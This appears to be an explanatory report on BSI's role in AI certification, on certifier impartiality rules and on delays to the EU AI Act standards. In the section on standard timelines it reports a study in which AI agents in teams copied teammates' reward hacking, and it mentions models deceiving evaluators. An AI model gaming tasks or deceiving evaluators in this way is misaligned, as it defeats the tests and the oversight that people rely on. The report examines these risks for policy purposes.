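Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported pollution as below the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Auditors in the reformed group were 80% less likely to report compliance falsely. In response, the plants cut average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones.

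The 29% is not an estimate for BSI. Audits in Gujarat often cost less than the measurements they were supposed to include, and the regulator gave the reports little more than a cursory check. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply in other sectors, and they cannot tell which part of the reform produced them. But Gujarat's rules already required auditors to be recertified every two years and limited them to three consecutive years at one plant, and these safeguards had not prevented false reports. Some auditors also worked in both groups at once and reported more truthfully in the reformed one, which suggests that the incentives, rather than a few dishonest people, caused the false reporting.

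The surprise repeat measurement would be the easiest reform to copy. It could work for BSI's new performance tests if an accreditor or regulator had a second laboratory repeat a sample of them. It would not work well for a management system, because there is no true reading to compare with the auditor's.

The case against BSI rests on these incentives, not on a documented instance of a biased AI certificate. The lack of a documented instance is less reassuring than it would be if BSI were more open. Under its *Certification Business Policy*, BSI does not publish complaints against itself or its clients unless a court requires it. A public directory shows whether a client's certificate is current, suspended or withdrawn within the last month, but not how often BSI turns applicants down.

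### The rules for certifiers

Certifiers work under impartiality rules, mostly from a general standard called ISO/IEC 17021-1. Its main provisions appear in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist used by NABCB, India's accreditation body. Neither a certifier nor any organisation it controls may offer consultancy on management systems. If a related company has advised a client, the recognised remedy is for the certifier to wait two years before certifying that client. These rules matter for BSI because its group includes a consulting business.

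Certifiers must also consult interested parties about threats to their impartiality, and BSI has appointed independent committees around the world to do this. Accreditation bodies check the certifiers. According to Sigman, they do this every year by reviewing a certifier's procedures and the competence of its audit teams, and by watching it carry out an audit.

ISO and IEC did not publish AI-specific rules for certifiers until July 2025, nearly 19 months after ISO/IEC 42001 itself. Those rules, ISO/IEC 42006, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (2025), bar certifiers from advising their ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and from carrying out clients' internal audits, even under another name. Every auditor must know about AI, and the team together must be able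 to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system that failed.

One of BSI's services comes close to what these rules forbid. BSI offers an optional "pre-certification" assessment, which its ISO/IEC 42001 brochure describes as a way to establish gaps and readiness. ISO/IEC 42006 allows a visit before the audit if its only purpose is to settle the scope and see whether the client is ready. Telling a company that it has no procedure for assessing impacts is probably within the rule, but recommending a particular procedure is not. Whether an assessment complies therefore depends largely on what the assessor says in a private meeting.

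BSI warned of a "wild west" of unchecked providers and a shortage of qualified auditors when it launched the British edition of ISO/IEC 42006, according to National Technology News (*BSI launches AI audit standard amidst 'wild west' of unchecked providers*). The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, supports BSI's description of the market. It counted more than 524 companies selling AI assurance, of which independent third parties were a fairly small share.

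But BSI had also issued certificates before the new rules existed, including one to KPMG Australia. Its British and Dutch accreditations for ISO/IEC 42001 followed in November 2025, as ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA to deliver certification* reported. The general ban on consultancy already applied to the early audits, but there was no agreed test of whether the auditors understood AI. Certificates from 2024 are due for a full new audit in 2027, and by then accreditors will have ISO/IEC 42006 to judge the certifiers by.

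## Whether standards written by consensus can keep up with frontier AI

Critics see delays like the wait for ISO/IEC 42006 as inherent in the standards system. A standard needs agreement among companies, researchers, public bodies and countries, which usually takes years, while frontier AI developers release new models every few months. They also argue that even a fast committee would struggle with many frontier risks, because researchers do not yet agree on how to measure them.

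These criticisms are about the European and international committees. BSI takes part in those committees but cannot control how fast they work, since JTC 21 alone has members from more than 20 countries.

### The timetable of the AI Act standards

The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to write standards for the AI Act by April 2025. In September 2024 the two bodies warned of significant delays. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced the original request and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision. CEN and CENELEC missed both deadlines, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act*, updated in October 2026.

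CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on 12 July 2026, nearly 38 months after the original request. The Commission cited it three months later, in a decision that Digital Policy Alert identifies as Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274.

Some of that time went on the kind of argument critics have in mind, including the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001, which reportedly held up the work for more than a year. But the Commission also sent its request 14 months before the final Act appeared, so the drafters started from a proposal that lawmakers were still changing. In a presentation to EU governments, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), JTC 21 added that the subject was new and technically complex, and that many of the experts who joined had never drafted a standard.

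The other standards are further behind. The drafters finished a text on risk management in December 2025 and sent it to the Commission before public consultation, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). Consultation began in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* (2026) gives a publication date of 30 March 2027. The German standards body DIN (2026) took comments on the draft until 11 November. Luxembourg's Portail Qualité also lists drafts on logging, transparency and computer vision.

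If the risk management standard appears on time and the Commission again takes three months to cite it, companies will have about five months to adapt before the first high-risk duties begin.

### Why the EU postponed the high-risk duties

Those duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses listed in the Act, and a year later for AI in regulated products. Lawmakers postponed the first date by 16 months, to December 2027, and the second by a year. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gives two main reasons in its recitals. The standards were late, as were the official guidance and common specifications that might have filled the gap. Member states had also been slow to set up the national authorities and assessment arrangements that the Act needs.

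The lack of standards was probably the larger reason. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had first proposed tying the start of the duties to the availability of standards.

But late standards did not force a postponement. Companies may ignore harmonised standards and interpret the Act for themselves, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* points out. The Commission could also have written common specifications. Lawmakers decided that starting without standards or specifications would raise companies' costs too much. The legal scholar Raposo (2026) objects in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only delayed the underlying problem, which Raposo believes is excessive demands on high-risk AI. If that is right, finishing the standards will not solve it.

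For some products, the delay will last well beyond December 2027. Under a grace period in the Act, hiring tools put on the market before that date don't have to meet the new duties until their design changes significantly. Companies can keep selling the same model until then, so job applicants could face such tools for years.

### Risks without an agreed measurement

For *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards and focused on bias in large language models. Bias shows why measurement matters, because a committee can specify a numerical measure of it more easily for simpler systems than for large language models.

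American regulators use a "four-fifths rule", under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's may indicate discrimination. If a hiring tool picks 50 of 100 men and 35 of 100 women, the women's rate is 70% of the men's, which is below the threshold. A language model has no single selection rate, because it writes text in response to all kinds of requests. It might recommend as many women as men but describe the women less warmly. Its developer also updates it often, and other companies build products on it that the developer has never seen.

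Roberts and Ziosi found that existing bias standards mostly assume simpler systems, and that experts have not settled what fairness means for language models. One interviewee said that even a standard based on the four-fifths rule would be illegal to use in Britain.

Bias is one of the better-studied problems in AI. Roberts and Ziosi caution that their case does not represent every issue, but a committee would probably find it even harder to agree on a test for whether a model deceives its evaluators.

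### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

By October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose AI models, including frontier models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its 2025 request covers ten areas, from risk management to conformity assessment, all for high-risk systems. According to MLex's *EU's wait-and-see approach leaves standards for AI models up in the air*, the Commission preferred to test the existing Code of Practice first. It would therefore be unfair to blame JTC 21 for having no standard on frontier models.

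Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office led the drafting of the Code, and around a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society could comment. Drafting ran from September 2024 to July 2025. It finished about two months after the legal deadline but took roughly a quarter as long as EN 18286. National standards bodies did not have to agree on the text. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) describes the Code as a way to help developers comply while outside bodies write the technical standards.

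Its chapter on safety and security is for developers of the most capable models. They must consider whether a model could help someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carry out serious cyberattacks or manipulate people on a large scale, and whether humans could lose control of it. A developer that signs the chapter promises to write a safety framework, test its models for these risks, decide what level of risk is acceptable and report serious incidents. It must also make people responsible for overseeing, managing, monitoring and independently checking risks, and give them enough money, staff and computing power.

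The Code was written quickly partly because it left difficult questions open. It leaves developers to set and justify their own limits on acceptable risk. More than a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret just one of the Code's commitments.

The Code also has less legal force than a cited standard. Developers can rely on it to show that they comply with the Act, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity.

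### How long a standard on a new risk would take

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, a November 2026 study by Sumer Vaid, gives a way to test the complaint that consensus standards are too slow. Vaid reported that AI agents working in teams copy one another's cheating. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate get away with it.

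The dates below assume that a committee starts writing a standard test for this on 1 January 2027, with no delay at the proposal stage. The ISO dates use the project lengths that Roberts and Ziosi give, which are 18, 24 or 36 months. The BSI date assumes a year's work, and the other dates are based on how long earlier documents took.

| Route | Publication |
|---|---|
| Pace of the Code of Practice | Late 2027 |
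| Fast-track BSI document | January 2028 |
| 18-month ISO project | July 2028 |
| 24-month ISO project | January 2029 |
| 36-month ISO project | January 2030 |
| Pace of EN 18286 | February 2030 |

A harmonised standard would take longer to gain legal effect, because the Commission would first have to request it and later cite it. JTC 21 would probably also have to start later. ETUC reported that in September 2025 CEN and CENELEC stopped registering projects unrelated to the Commission's existing request. The pause lasts until the requested drafts have gone through public consultation and the working groups have dealt with the comments.

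By July 2028, developers will probably have replaced the six models in Vaid's study several times. A standard could still be useful if newer agents behaved the same way. But the committee would have to agree on which tasks to use, how many agents to put in a team and how much copying counts as a failure, and one new study is not enough to build a consensus on any of these. Vaid also found that rejecting a teammate's cheat gave little protection, so the committee could not simply recommend that agents do so.

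### Standards for processes and tests for models

Defenders reply that management standards should outlast any particular model. EN 18286 requires a provider of high-risk AI to keep test records and report serious incidents, whether its product uses one model or several agents. The Code can also cover new risks without being rewritten. According to the European Commission, developers' duties to manage systemic risk already cover a model's autonomous abilities and its use in agents. Developers with those duties therefore have reason to act on Vaid's findings now.

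A process standard is a good answer to the complaint about speed, but it leaves the problem of measurement unsolved. One company might test two agents on one easy task and record that it had looked for copied cheating, while another might test thousands. An inspector with only a process standard would have little basis for calling the first company's effort inadequate. The Commission's request calls for test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where applicable, as well as procedures.

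Roberts and Ziosi propose that bodies such as ISO and IEC standardise processes and management practices for well-established problems, once experts broadly agree on them. Under their proposal, government AI safety institutes and industry groups would write the detailed tests for newer risks and revise them as models change. For example, a standard could require a company to evaluate its model, and the company could do so with a benchmark from MLCommons, an industry consortium.

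By this reasoning, ISO/IEC 42001 and EN 18286 are suitable work for BSI. The criticism would apply to anyone who presented them as enough to protect against frontier risks.

The proposal would let tests change faster, but it would give industry groups more say over what counts as a pass. Roberts and Ziosi acknowledge that companies have less incentive to agree on robust safety standards than on standards that make their products work together, so they still see a role for the traditional standards bodies, which governments already use. They also found that links between those bodies and the AI safety institutes appeared weak, and interviewees said OpenAI was largely absent from standards committees.

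The international committee on AI has nevertheless begun work closer to the frontier. In November 2025 it was developing documents on the risks of generative AI, the quality of systems that generate text, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. It also planned to add terms for AI agents to its basic vocabulary. If its members were still defining these terms, a standard for testing how agents influence one another was probably some way off.

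### What faster procedures cost

BSI has quicker formats than the British Standard. A sponsor can commission a publicly available specification (PAS), which BSI develops with a steering group and public consultation but without the full consensus that a British Standard needs. BSI publishes Flex documents in successive versions, so experts can correct them as they learn more. Flex suits a new risk better than a conventional standard does, because the first version doesn't have to settle everything. A Flex document on copied cheating could begin with common terms and a way to report results, and leave the pass mark until later.

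Neither format gives a presumption of conformity, which the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes as unique to harmonised standards. Sponsorship also affects which subjects get a PAS. ISO and IEC have a separate procedure, also called PAS, through which outside organisations submit their own specifications for approval. Roberts and Ziosi warn that this procedure is still slow compared with AI development and that its lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result. BSI's version works differently, but a PAS sponsored by an AI developer would raise a similar concern about capture.

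In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the AI Act standards. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would then give final comments before public consultation. If a draft passed the vote at the end of the consultation, CEN and CENELEC could publish it without the usual formal vote.

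Skipping the formal vote would make public consultation much less useful, because the committee would leave any comments for the next version. A charity could point out a serious gap in the standard on bias, persuade every expert on the committee, and still see the standard published with the gap. The Commission could refuse to cite the standard, but that would bring back the delay. People who comment through BSI would have the same problem, and BSI would lose its chance to vote on a corrected text.

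MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025) reported that leaders of several AI standards projects had asked for the consensus process to be reinstated. The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) also reported that committee members had warned that the measures could undermine consensus. CEN and CENELEC replied that the measures were temporary and that the consultation remained open to everyone. JTC 21's chair took the experts' concerns into account in a plan for implementing the measures.

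In standards committees, speed conflicts with broad participation. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable in standards work. Others said that new members slow a committee down by reopening questions it had almost settled. A small group of experienced drafters avoids these delays, but it favours people whose employers have paid them to attend for years.

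So far the measures have not brought the speed that was supposed to justify these drawbacks. CEN and CENELEC wanted the standards ready by the end of 2026, but the one on risk management is not due until March 2027. The measures probably did little to speed up EN 18286. Its working group had unanimously agreed on the draft by 14 October 2025, the day CEN and CENELEC began the meeting that adopted the measures, and the standard still went through a formal vote in June 2026.
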